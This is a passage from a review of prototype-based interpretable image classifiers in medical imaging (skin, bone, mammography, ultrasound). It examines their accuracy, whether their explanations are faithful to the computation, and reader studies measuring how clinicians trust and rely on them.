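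The hip model was far more accurate, but its prototypes were harder to justify. Its most important fracture prototype marked the joint between the ball of the thigh bone and its socket, while the break was often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines there may indicate arthritis and bone loss, which, like hip fractures, become more common with age. If so, the prototype helps identify patients at risk, but it does not locate the fracture. The next most important prototype marked a small bony projection below the neck of the thigh bone. The fracture was there in some images and higher up in others. Of the 42 fracture prototypes, 20 responded only to a view taken of immobile patients in the emergency room.

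High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the prototypes are medically sound. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* reports a clearer example, in which ProtoPNet classified microscope images of breast tissue. Accuracy was about 85% whether each class had one, two or ten prototypes. With two per class, three of the four prototypes were medically irrelevant. With ten per class, each class had only two distinct prototypes.

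As PIP-Net trained on MURA, the share of zero weights rose slowly and performance stayed fairly stable, so developers can shorten the scoring sheet with little loss of accuracy. But each remaining prototype may have to match a wider range of features. One prototype in the final MURA model matched different kinds of metal in different parts of the body. That grouping does little harm, but a prototype that matched both metal and fractures would be harmful.

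### Vertebral fractures on CT

*Enhancing Interpretability of Vertebrae Fracture Grading using Human-interpretable Prototypes* (Sinhamahapatra, Shit and colleagues, 2024) does include an ordinary network, but it uses CT, which produces slices through the body, rather than flat X-rays. The study graded collapsed vertebrae by how much height they had lost, with grade 2 meaning 25% to 40% and grade 3 meaning more. It left out grade 1 because radiologists often disagree on whether such a vertebra is healthy.

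Their model, ProtoVerse, adds a diversity loss to ProtoPNet:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{2}{c\,m(m-1)} \sum_{j=1}^{c} \sum_{k \neq l} \left(p_j^k \cdot p_j^l\right)^2$$

Here $c$ is the number of classes, $m$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $p_j^k$ is prototype $k$ of class $j$. The dot product is large when two prototypes point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so the loss discourages duplicates within a class. ProtoPNet repeated its prototypes for both fracture grades, whereas ProtoVerse's prototypes showed deformities in different parts of the vertebra.

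The test set had only 32 fractured vertebrae. The percentages in the study correspond to these numbers of correct grades:

| Model | Healthy (326) | Grade 2 (18) | Grade 3 (14) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 287 | 13 | 8 | 86.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 282 | 4 | 12 | 83.2% |
| ProtoVerse | 301 | 13 | 9 | 90.2% |

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues report that ProtoVerse significantly outperformed the ordinary network. Its lead came from correctly grading one more fractured vertebra and identifying 14 more healthy ones. Labelling every vertebra healthy would have given an overall accuracy of 91.1%, higher than ProtoVerse's. In five rounds of cross-validation on the training data, the average accuracy over the three classes was 76.4% for ProtoVerse and 70.9% for the ordinary network, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.094). The study gives no sign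 that prototypes reduce accuracy, but it is too small to rule out a moderate loss.

Both ProtoPNet and ProtoVerse learned a "healthy" prototype that showed the windpipe. Most of the chest vertebrae in the data were intact, so a nearby windpipe predicted a healthy label.

Two radiologists rated the three closest prototypes for each fractured test case. They judged most of these prototypes relevant to the grade in 100% and 84% of cases, respectively, but found most of the matching regions visually similar in only 59% and 65%. Radiologists may therefore accept a prototype as relevant even when they don't see the visual similarity that the score is supposed to measure.

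### Knee osteoarthritis and bone health

Prototypes can also improve a model without being part of its explanation. ClinNet grades knee osteoarthritis on X-rays from 0 to 4. It stores prototypes of each grade to stabilise its features, as Li and Zhou (2026), in *ClinNet*, explain, but its visual explanation consists of maps of where it looks on the inner and outer sides of the knee. The model calculates the difference between the two sides as

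$$F_{\text{asym}} = \lvert z_M - z_L \rvert$$

where $z_M$ and $z_L$ are vectors for the inner and outer sides. This builds in a comparison that radiologists make and that a single-patch prototype cannot represent.

Li and Zhou report an accuracy of 76.8%, which is hard to compare with results from other studies. *Automatic grading of knee osteoarthritis with a plain radiograph radiomics model* cites one earlier deep-learning system with an accuracy of 71% and another, which used several views and prior knowledge, with 96%. The studies used different images, and such differences can easily outweigh any effect of prototypes. Fracture results are hard to compare for the same reason. *Deep learning approach based on a patch residual* describes a model without prototypes that detected 89% of subtle elbow fractures in children and correctly identified 92% of healthy elbows. Both figures are well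 above PIP-Net's on ankles, but the joints, patients and labels all differ.

*ProtoMedX* (2025) presents a prototype model for classifying bone health, the first to its authors' knowledge. The model combines images with clinical data and compares whole images instead of patches, partly because a patch prototype and its heatmap can differ in quality. In one example, a sharp prototype had a diffuse heatmap, and in another, a blurred prototype had a well-focused one. Two examples cannot show how common this mismatch is, but a developer who checks only the prototype pictures could miss it.

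### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

On skin lesions, the original ProtoPNet is usually less accurate than ordinary networks. Correia and colleagues found no loss of accuracy, but their version pooled several matches and drew every prototype from a different training image. PIP-Net, HierViT (tested on Derm7pt by Gallée and colleagues) and Santiago and colleagues' model perform about as well as ordinary networks of similar size. It is therefore doubtful that dermoscopy involves the general trade-off between accuracy and transparency that Borra and colleagues assume. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* still describes matching the accuracy of opaque models as an unsolved problem, though its tests use only photographs of animals and cars.

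The ordinary networks in the skin comparisons were designed between 2014 and 2021. None of these studies included a large foundation model, so they do not show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by choosing prototypes over the best opaque system available in 2026.

Some of the accuracy has also come from weakening the link between the prototypes and the diagnosis. The prototypes of Santiago and colleagues follow averages of many vectors, unlike ProtoPNet's, so the cases shown beside them are only the nearest examples. CausalProto's formula for the final prediction uses an additional network that combines the lesion's vector with the examples of surroundings. The formula does not include the lesion prototypes that the doctor sees.

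Nobody yet knows how much accuracy a classifier loses on bone X-rays by using prototypes. Training an ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny on the same hip and ankle images as PIP-Net, and scoring it on the same test sets, would give a first estimate.

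## Whether the explanation matches the computation

An accurate classifier can still give a misleading explanation. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model computed. Part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet and PIP-Net compute the class score by summing prototype matches, so describing the score as that sum is faithful. However, the network finds matches by comparing vectors, and its design does not guarantee that a match means what a doctor sees in the two patches.

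### What a partial list of matches settles

The sum is exact only if it includes every prototype, which for ProtoPNet in the mammogram study by Pathak and colleagues meant almost 400 per image.

For PIP-Net, simple arithmetic shows when a partial list is enough. Every presence score lies between 0 and 1, so an unlisted prototype can add at most its full weight. If $S$ is the set of listed prototypes, they settle a malignant diagnosis on their own when

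$$\sum_{d \in S} p_d\,(w_{d,\text{mal}} - w_{d,\text{ben}}) \;>\; \sum_{d \notin S} \max(0,\; w_{d,\text{ben}} - w_{d,\text{mal}})$$

The three-row scoring sheet in the PIP-Net example gave 4.5 points for malignant and 3.2 for benign. If the doctor saw only Prototype 1, malignant would lead by 4.5 points, but the two missing prototypes could add up to 7 points for benign. Adding Prototype 3 reduces the lead to 2.1, but Prototype 2 could still add 4 points for benign, so the doctor needs all three rows to determine the model's diagnosis. In ProtoPNet, a single similarity can reach about 9, so a doctor can infer very little about the diagnosis from a few listed matches when hundreds are missing.

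Elhadri and colleagues found less mathematical analysis in recent papers on prototype networks than in early ones, and the analysis they found covered only the prototypes after projection. Chen and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, and a doctor cannot use it to determine how many matches are enough to settle a diagnosis.

### How much of the image one cell draws on

The receptive field of a number in the network is the set of pixels that can affect it. A filter of 3 by 3 cells in the first layer covers 3 by 3 pixels. The same filter in the second layer combines neighbouring results of the first, so it draws on 5 by 5 pixels. The width grows with each layer $l$ according to

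$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the filter and $s_i$ is the step with which layer $i$ moves across its input. A layer with a step of 2 halves the grid and doubles the growth in every later layer. Two layers of 3-by-3 filters give a width of 5, a halving layer with 2-by-2 filters raises it to 6, and two more 3-by-3 layers raise it to 14. After dozens of layers, the receptive field can be wider than the image.

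Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated receptive fields for the layers used in earlier prototype papers in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. In most of these layers, every cell of the final grid draws on the whole image. The lowest average was about 70% of the image, for VGG-19. Yet the box usually drawn to mark a prototype match encloses only the top 5% of the similarity map, after the map has been enlarged on the assumption that each cell describes the pixels at its own position.

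A pixel that can affect a cell may have almost no influence on it. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, deleted pixels in order of their estimated influence on a match. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 layers, the similarity fell below a fifth of its original value, on average, after they deleted less than 2% of the image. With VGG-19 layers, the same drop required deleting about 7%, even though VGG-19 has a smaller theoretical receptive field. The match therefore depends heavily on a small area, which the box may or may not mark.

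### Boxes in the wrong place

Xu-Darme and colleagues compared the standard display with two post-hoc methods that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. SmoothGrads measures how sensitive the score is to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image. Prototypical relevance propagation (PRP) divides the score among the inputs of each layer, layer by layer, down to the pixels. For each method, they deleted up to 2% of the image, starting with the pixels ranked most important, and recorded how much of the similarity score remained.

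In ProtoTree, trained on birds, prototypes kept an average of 98% of their similarity when the pixels came from the standard display, compared with about 77% when they came from PRP, so the standard display was marking pixels that had little effect on similarity. In ProtoPNet with ResNet-50 layers, the figures were 39% and 31%. This gap is smaller, probably because ProtoPNet used photographs cropped to the bird, so even an imprecise box was likely to include something relevant.

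The dataset includes outlines of the birds, so Xu-Darme and colleagues could also count the prototypes and test patches that seemed to show background. They counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its marked pixels lay on the bird.

| Model | Prototypes, standard display | Prototypes, PRP | Test patches, standard display | Test patches, PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 0.5% | 51.9% | 0.5% |
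| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 8.8% | 8.0% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19 | 15.4% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 16.6% |

A developer who trusted ProtoTree's boxes would conclude that the model often recognised birds by branches and sky, and might remove prototypes that worked properly. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite earlier work in which imprecise boxes hid a real fault, the network's reliance on an irrelevant mark. They needed post-hoc heatmaps to check a model that is supposed to be interpretable without them, which complicates the case against post-hoc explanation.

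The same problem may affect the medical results, because PIP-Net also places its rectangles by the position of the matching cell. Nauta and colleagues found that a hip prototype marked the joint, while the break was often slightly lower. Part of that distance could have come from the way the rectangle was placed. Tracing the score back to the pixels would show how much.

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the box from the other side. They left everything inside it untouched and deliberately altered the rest of the image to weaken the strongest match. If the match depended only on the box, nothing would change. They measured how much similarity was lost and how far the box moved from its old position $b$ to its new position $b'$:

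$$\text{location change} = 1 - \frac{\lvert b \cap b' \rvert}{\lvert b \cup b' \rvert}$$

This is 0 if the two boxes coincide and 1 if they do not overlap at all. The results for birds were as follows:

| Model | Similarity lost | Location change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
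| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

TesNet is a variant of ProtoPNet that projects patch vectors onto the prototypes instead of measuring distances, and Sacha and colleagues suspect this makes it more stable. ProtoPNet did worse on car photographs than on birds: its similarity fell by 28.4% and its accuracy by 10 points. The alterations were chosen to do damage, so these are worst cases. Ordinary differences in the background would probably change the match much less.

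### Making the box more accurate

Sacha and colleagues also tried to train the problem away. Their software passes each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the box masked, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps $s$ and $\bar{s}$:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \lVert s - \bar{s} \rVert_2$$

It also covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise. Together, these measures reduced ProtoPNet's loss of similarity from 23.7% to 1.7% and its location change from 24.0% to 8.5%, without changing accuracy on unaltered bird images. They hardly improved ProtoPool.

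The double pass lengthens training by about 40%, while the rectangles add almost no time. Used alone, the rectangles cut the loss of similarity to 5.0% and raised accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. They are an obvious thing to try on medical models, but they need more care there than on birds. A bird is still recognisable with a wing covered, but a rectangle over the only fracture in an X-ray leaves a healthy-looking image labelled "abnormal".

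Carmichael and colleagues instead changed the architecture. Their model, PixPNet, takes its grid from a layer where the receptive field is still small, and the software displays exactly that field. On uncropped bird photographs, a version with VGG-13 layers was 75.3% accurate when each cell drew on 9.7% of the image on average, and 78.1% when each drew on 33.5%. A version with newer layers, in which each cell drew on the whole image, reached 81.8%, though some of this gain may come from the layers rather than the wider field.

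A test of the display started with random noise and restored the original image's pixels in order of importance. The VGG-13 version with the small receptive field recovered its original similarity after 13.0% of the pixels were restored when the exact receptive fields set the order, but only after 84.1% when the standard enlargement set it.

PixPNet also shortens the full explanation of a class score. It adds up the similarities to the class's ten prototypes without weighting them, so the full explanation has 10 numbers, compared with 4,000 for a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes. A doctor could then see every match that counts toward the score.

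Carmichael and colleagues compared PixPNet with published results for other models. Those results may overstate the other models' performance, because the public code for ProtoPNet and its successors used accuracy on the test images to guide training. Carmichael and colleagues used a separate validation set instead.

In medicine, the right size of receptive field depends on the diagnostic sign. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a receptive field of 9.7% is a square about 70 pixels wide. That may be enough for a crack in a bone or a cluster of irregular dots, but a network that only compares such squares cannot detect that one half of a mole differs from the other. A network with a receptive field of 100% can represent asymmetry in a single vector, but then a small box no longer correctly shows where the evidence came from. Wienholt and colleagues' MedicalPatchNet, which classifies each square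 of a chest X-ray separately, shows that strictly limiting the receptive field need not reduce accuracy, at least for chest findings.

### Alike to the network, but not to a person

A correctly placed box still doesn't show the doctor how two patches are alike. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argued that ProtoPNet is interpretable only if the network scores patches as similar exactly when a person would see them as similar. They tested both halves of this condition on images of birds.

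The first experiment made changes to correctly classified photographs that were too small for a person to notice. After the changes, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the stomach in the photograph more strongly than it had matched the head. Across 200 test images, such changes moved at least one of the five strongest matches in 99.5% of images with ResNet-18 layers and 93.0% with ResNet-34 layers.

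Adversarial training, which uses altered images as training examples, reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. But accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%. A 20-point loss would hardly be acceptable in a diagnostic model, and the explanations could still be manipulated in about a third of images.

In their second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint artefacts, to all pictures of a random half of the bird species, rather than deliberately altering individual images. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and original pictures. Accuracy was 80% to 82% on test images with the same pattern of compression, but 45% to 50% on the original files. In the examples they published, removing the compression sharply reduced the similarity between patches that would look unchanged to a person.

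The networks had evidently learned to use the compression, but the explanations showed heads and wings. A doctor cannot tell from a prototype picture that a match depends on something people don't notice. Such matches could easily occur in medicine, where datasets combine images from several hospitals and devices.

The remedy for compression reduced accuracy much less than adversarial training did. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of the images during training, regardless of species, accuracy was 76% to 78% on original files and 75% to 77% on the compressed mixture. The similarities became steadier, though some erratic changes remained.

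Baniecki and Biecek found that the most accurate of three bird classifiers reached 85.7% accuracy when its prototypes came from photographs of cars, compared with 87.2% when they came from photographs of birds. The last layer can apparently classify birds well from similarities that mean nothing to a person.

### Replies from newer designs

PIP-Net's label-free training addresses likeness directly by aligning two altered copies of each patch, but it can only teach the network to ignore the kinds of change developers include. It also does not shrink the receptive field. None of the three studies of location tested PIP-Net.

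Elhadri and colleagues describe LucidPPN, which separates colour from shape and texture when it learns prototypes. An explanation can then show whether two patches match in colour. This would help a dermatologist judge a match with a blue-whitish veil. It would not help with a pigment network, which depends on the pattern of the mesh, because shape and texture remain unexplained.

Developers can also change one property of a patch, such as its hue, and record how far the similarity falls. Elhadri and colleagues consider this faithful because it measures the classifier's own response. They are more doubtful about having a vision-language model describe the match, since the description would reflect what that second model detects in the image.

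ProtoPFaith, another design in the survey, replaces the enlarged similarity map with Shapley values, which come from game theory. Each pixel's value is how much it adds to the match with a prototype, averaged over all the orders in which the pixels could be added. Shapley values have proven mathematical properties that the enlarged map lacks, such as adding up to the total, but they still don't explain why the pixels matter.

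### Measuring consistency and stability

Carmichael and colleagues used two existing measures, consistency and stability, that can compare designs without asking people. A prototype is consistent if its box contains the same annotated body part in at least 80% of the test images of its class that show the part. Stability is the share of images in which the box contains the same body parts before and after random noise is added.

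| Model | Consistent prototypes | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 21.5% | 24.4% |
| ProtoPNet | 24.9% | 58.9% |
| ProtoPool | 35.7% | 58.4% |
| TesNet | 63.1% | 66.1% |
| PixPNet, receptive field 9.7% | 66.9% | 45.0% |
| PixPNet, receptive field 100% | 56.4% | 64.7% |
| SDFA-SA | 73.2% | 73.5% |

SDFA-SA, which trains deep layers to keep the similarity structure of shallower ones, scored highest on both consistency and stability without restricting the receptive field. PixPNet's small receptive field made its prototypes more consistent than ProtoPNet's but less stable.

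High scores on both measures don't prove that an explanation is faithful. The measures use a 72 by 72 pixel window for every model, whatever its receptive field, and record only what lies inside that window. The window could fall on the beak in every image even if the prototype's score depended on the background. Carmichael and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed window is a weakness.

### Birds, cars and medical images

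Hoffmann and colleagues tested only images of birds, and Xu-Darme, Sacha and their colleagues tested images of birds and cars. The argument about receptive fields also applies to skin and bone images, because the size of the field depends on the network's layers and not on what the picture shows. But how much a diagnosis changes when the surroundings change depends on training, so the percentages for bird images may not hold for medical ones. Misplaced boxes may be less of a problem in dermoscopy, because the lesion often fills much of the frame, as the bird does in cropped photographs.

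Medical studies have mostly tested whether prototypes agree with medical knowledge, rather than whether they match the model's computation. Pathak and colleagues counted a mammogram prototype as relevant if its patch covered the centre of an annotated abnormality in at least one of the training images that matched it best. They also measured purity, the share of a prototype's best-matching patches that showed its most common type of abnormality. A prototype could score well on both measures and still depend on tissue outside the patch. Conversely, ProtoPNet's patches came from the standard enlargement of its similarity map, so some prototypes that seemed irrelevant may have been responding to a nearby abnormality.

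In Sinhamahapatra and colleagues' bone CT study, the two radiologists often saw little similarity between the regions that the model had matched.

Researchers could run several of the bird tests on existing medical models. The test by Sacha and colleagues needs only a trained model and a set of images, without annotations. The background count by Xu-Darme and colleagues needs outlines, which Correia and colleagues already had for the lesions in their ISIC images. MURA has no outlines of fractures or implants, so a radiologist would have to draw them before researchers could do a similar count for bone.

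## What the explanations do for clinicians

Even an explanation that matches the classifier's computation helps a patient only if the clinician understands it and makes better decisions because of it. To test this, researchers have to show people explanations and record what they do. Most such tests of part-prototype networks have used lay volunteers and everyday photographs, and a few have used clinicians.

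### Can people follow a prototype explanation?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 experiments with 50 online volunteers each. In the experiments on prototype networks, volunteers judged the networks' identifications of bird species. They saw neither the species name the network had chosen nor the correct one, so they had to rely on the explanation rather than on knowledge of birds.

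In one task, they saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated their confidence that it was correct. The table includes two kinds of heatmap, from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of the image:

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
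| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues attribute volunteers' belief in wrong predictions to confirmation bias, the tendency to find support for a claim one has already been given. Volunteers were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones with ProtoPNet's explanations, believing the right ones about 20 percentage points more often, but that is still little help. If a network is right about 80 birds in 100, a volunteer would believe 69 of its predictions at these rates, and 85% of those would be correct, barely more than the 80% expected from believing every prediction. Of the 31 predictions the volunteer rejected, about 21 would have been correct.

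The experiment had no group without explanations, because a prediction with neither a name nor an explanation would have given the volunteers no information. It therefore doesn't show whether the explanations made the volunteers more trusting or whether they would have tended to answer "correct" anyway.

In a harder task, volunteers saw four predictions for the same bird, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Guessing would give 25%. When the network had identified the bird correctly, volunteers picked the correct prediction 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet, 33.8% with ProtoTree and 71.2% with Grad-CAM. When the network was wrong, the result for Grad-CAM fell to 26.4%, about the level of guessing. Kim and colleagues did not test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree in this task on birds that the network had misidentified.

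The volunteers also had an easier task than real users would. The full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests, so Kim and colleagues hid ProtoPNet's scores and weights and asked the volunteers to make only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's path.

The volunteers still liked explanations, even though the explanations did little to help them notice mistakes. They were willing to give up more accuracy for explanations when the risk was higher. On average, they would switch to an unexplained model only if it was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in a low-risk setting such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate in a high-risk one such as self-driving cars.

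In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) objected to parts of this design. They considered graded ratings unreliable when people disagree about what each grade means, and they found that the usual rectangles often include areas the prototype did not match. They therefore outlined the area of the strongest match and asked online workers to make simple choices instead of giving graded ratings. The workers, who had passed a test, saw images of birds, cars, and groups of cat-like and dog-like animals.

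The workers judged whether the prototype showed a meaningful part of the object, whether the prototype and the matching patch showed the same thing, and, from the ten strongest matches, which class the network had chosen.

| Model | Prototypes judged acceptable | Matches judged similar | Network's choice guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
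| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |

The high figures in the last column are weaker evidence than they seem. Each match came with its class number and a confidence percentage, so workers could find the answer by tallying class numbers without looking at the birds. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the ten strongest matches were enough to reproduce the network's decision, which was true of only 12% of ProtoPool's decisions on birds.

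People can follow the addition but often can't see the resemblance that the numbers represent. This is a serious weakness, because the resemblance is the part of the explanation that clinicians are best placed to check.

Davoodi and colleagues suggest that this is because a prototype can help classify images correctly as long as images of its own class are closer to it than images of other classes, even if they are still far away. TesNet was about 88% accurate with just one prototype for each of seven animal groups, although its matches looked very little alike. A network that separates melanomas from moles has only two classes to distinguish, so it may also work with matches that look this different.

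### Ten clinicians with prototypes

*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested how trained people use such explanations in their own field, which bird photographs can't show. The study adapted ProtoPNet to estimate fetal age from an ultrasound image of the head. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar each assessed 65 images three times, at least a day apart. They worked alone at first, then with the model's estimate, and finally with the estimate, heatmaps and matching prototypes.

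The sonographers' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 when the explanation was added, though the second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of the sonographers would have done better to copy it. Their reluctance to defer to the model is all the more surprising because they normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, and had no training in judging age by eye.

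The effect of the explanations varied widely around the average. Six clinicians became more accurate with them, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6 days. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would improve, so a hospital could not have identified those clinicians in advance.

Some of the comments show what went wrong. One clinician wrote that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another lost interest and stopped looking at the model's predictions. A third felt that proof of the algorithm's accuracy was all the explanation they needed, a view close to that of Ghassemi and colleagues.

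The explanations were also shorter than usual, so length alone doesn't explain the confusion. Nicolson and colleagues had removed small weights until four prototypes accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning on average, up from 42%. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the small improvement.

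### Does explained advice improve diagnosis?

The largest of these reader studies with clinicians comes from dermoscopy, but it did not use prototypes. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier trained on 3,611 images in which 14 dermatologists had marked and named the relevant features. The classifier looks for signs such as thick branched lines or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the signs and outlines them on the image. This design is closer to a concept bottleneck model than to ProtoPNet.

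In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and nevi first without AI, then with the classifier's diagnosis, and then with both the diagnosis and its explanation. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2%, 72.3% and 73.2%, respectively. The classifier's diagnosis clearly improved accuracy, but the extra 0.9 points with the explanation could easily be chance (p = 0.34). With explanations, 52 clinicians did better than with the diagnosis alone, 34 did worse and 30 did the same. Each clinician diagnosed only about 15 lesions per phase, so a single lesion could move a clinician from one group to another.

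Clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses did rise, by 12%, and their trust in the classifier rose by 18%. Both increases were significant. As in the ultrasound study, everyone saw the explanations last. In that phase clinicians also learned how certain the classifier was, so the explanations may not account for the whole rise.

Experienced users of dermoscopy gained slightly more from the explanations. Clinicians who rarely performed dermoscopy had the highest accuracy with plain advice, and their accuracy fell the most when explanations were added. This does not fit well with the idea that explanations mainly help less experienced doctors. However, the correlation with experience was weak (0.2), and Chanda and colleagues would need a larger sample of each group to confirm it.

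*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a more favourable result for chest X-rays. Radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 images. Balanced accuracy was 79.1% for those given unexplained advice and 83.8% for those given explained advice, a significant difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so the explanations seem to have helped by reducing false alarms. Each radiologist received only one kind of advice, so practice cannot explain the gain, though it might in the studies with a fixed order.

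Explanations can therefore improve diagnosis, but they can't be relied on to do so. The task, the readers and the type of explanation all differed between the skin and chest experiments, and any of these could have caused the different results.

### Following wrong advice

A doctor over-relies on a classifier by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies on it by rejecting it when it is right. Overall accuracy combines these two errors, so it can stay the same even when both change. In an invented example with rates close to those of Chanda and colleagues, a classifier correctly classifies 80 of 100 lesions. There are only two possible diagnoses, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice is right.

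| Advice | Doctor | Lesions, plain advice | Lesions, explained advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Follows it | 65 | 66 | Correct diagnosis |
| Correct | Rejects it | 15 | 14 | Mistake through under-reliance |
| Wrong | Follows it | 13 | 14 | Mistake through over-reliance |
| Wrong | Rejects it | 7 | 6 | Correct diagnosis |

When the classifier explains its advice, the doctor agrees with it 80 times instead of 78 but still makes 72 correct diagnoses. The additional agreement corrects one diagnosis and makes another wrong. If the new error is a melanoma that the classifier called benign, and the correction only spares a patient the unnecessary removal of a mole, patients are worse off even though accuracy has not changed.

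In Chanda and colleagues' study, explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the classifier from 77.1% to 79.5%, a small but significant increase. When the classifier was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase was not significant (confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9 points), so the study neither shows nor rules out that explanations made over-reliance worse. Explanations did not solve the problem, since clinicians given a full explanation still agreed with about two thirds of the wrong diagnoses.

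Some doctors who agree with a classifier's wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake alone, since a lesion that misleads a classifier may mislead a doctor too. The rate of agreement with wrong diagnoses is therefore only an upper limit on the rate of over-reliance. To measure over-reliance, researchers need to know what each doctor thought before seeing the classifier's advice.

Nicolson and colleagues had this information. They used an established measure, the weight of advice, which compares a clinician's first estimate $\hat{y}_1$ with the final one $\hat{y}_2$ and the model's estimate $\hat{y}_m$:

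$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_2}{\hat{y}_1 - \hat{y}_m}$$

A clinician who first estimates 150 days, sees the model's estimate of 170 and settles on 163 has a weight of advice of 0.65, the average in the study before explanations were shown. Moving towards the model was appropriate if the true age is 165 days, because the model was closer than the clinician. If the true age is 155 days, the clinician was closer, and Nicolson and colleagues count the move as over-reliance.

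Their definition counts a move toward the model's estimate as over-reliance when that estimate was less accurate than the clinician's first one, even if the move improved the answer. If the true age is 158 days, the clinician's first estimate was off by 8 days and the model's by 12, so the move counts as over-reliance even though the final estimate is off by only 5.

The average weight of advice rose from 0.65 to 0.71 with explanations, and the share of appropriate decisions rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, but neither change was significant. Under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, as one might expect when the model is much more accurate than the people it advises.

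The clearest warning about prototypes comes from a study of lung scans, *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024), which tested Proto-Caps, an earlier model from the group that developed HierViT. Like HierViT, Proto-Caps scores named features, such as the sharpness of a nodule's margin, and shows example images for them, but the vectors of the nearest prototypes determine its diagnosis, so the examples are part of the computation.

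Six radiologists rated the malignancy of 36 nodules. They saw only the model's rating for a third of the nodules, the rating and feature scores for another third, and the rating, scores and example images for the rest. Half of the model's ratings in each group were deliberately wrong. Of the three conditions, scores with examples led to the highest accuracy when the model was right and the lowest when it was wrong. When the model was wrong, the radiologists were about as accurate with scores alone as with no explanation. Their confidence in wrong ratings also tended to rise with the amount of explanation.

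The result for wrong advice with examples rests on only 36 readings, six nodules for each of six radiologists. The radiologists also judged a single flat slice without the patient's history, whereas they normally scroll through the whole scan, and the uncertainty may have made them easier to persuade. The model's reported accuracy was 93%, so in practice it would be wrong far less than half the time, and the benefit from correct advice would count for more. But Gallée and colleagues cite an experiment with text in which explanations also helped people when the system was right and misled them when it was wrong.

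They also cite a result that points the other way. In tasks with tables and text, examples gave people better signals that a prediction was unreliable than lists of features did. An example that plainly doesn't fit can be a warning, but only if people notice the poor fit and take it seriously. The radiologists in the lung study apparently did not do so often enough.

### Trust is a poor measure of success

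Developers often want explanations to increase trust. In the systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust*, four of seven medical imaging studies found that explanations did so, two found little or no effect and one was unclear. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which gave participants heatmaps and yes-or-no advice, qualified radiographers' trust ratings fell from 3.9 out of 5 before the study to 3.2 at the end, and students' ratings fell from 4.1 to 3.4. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians trusted a model that came with example-based explanations about as much as a conventional clinical score.

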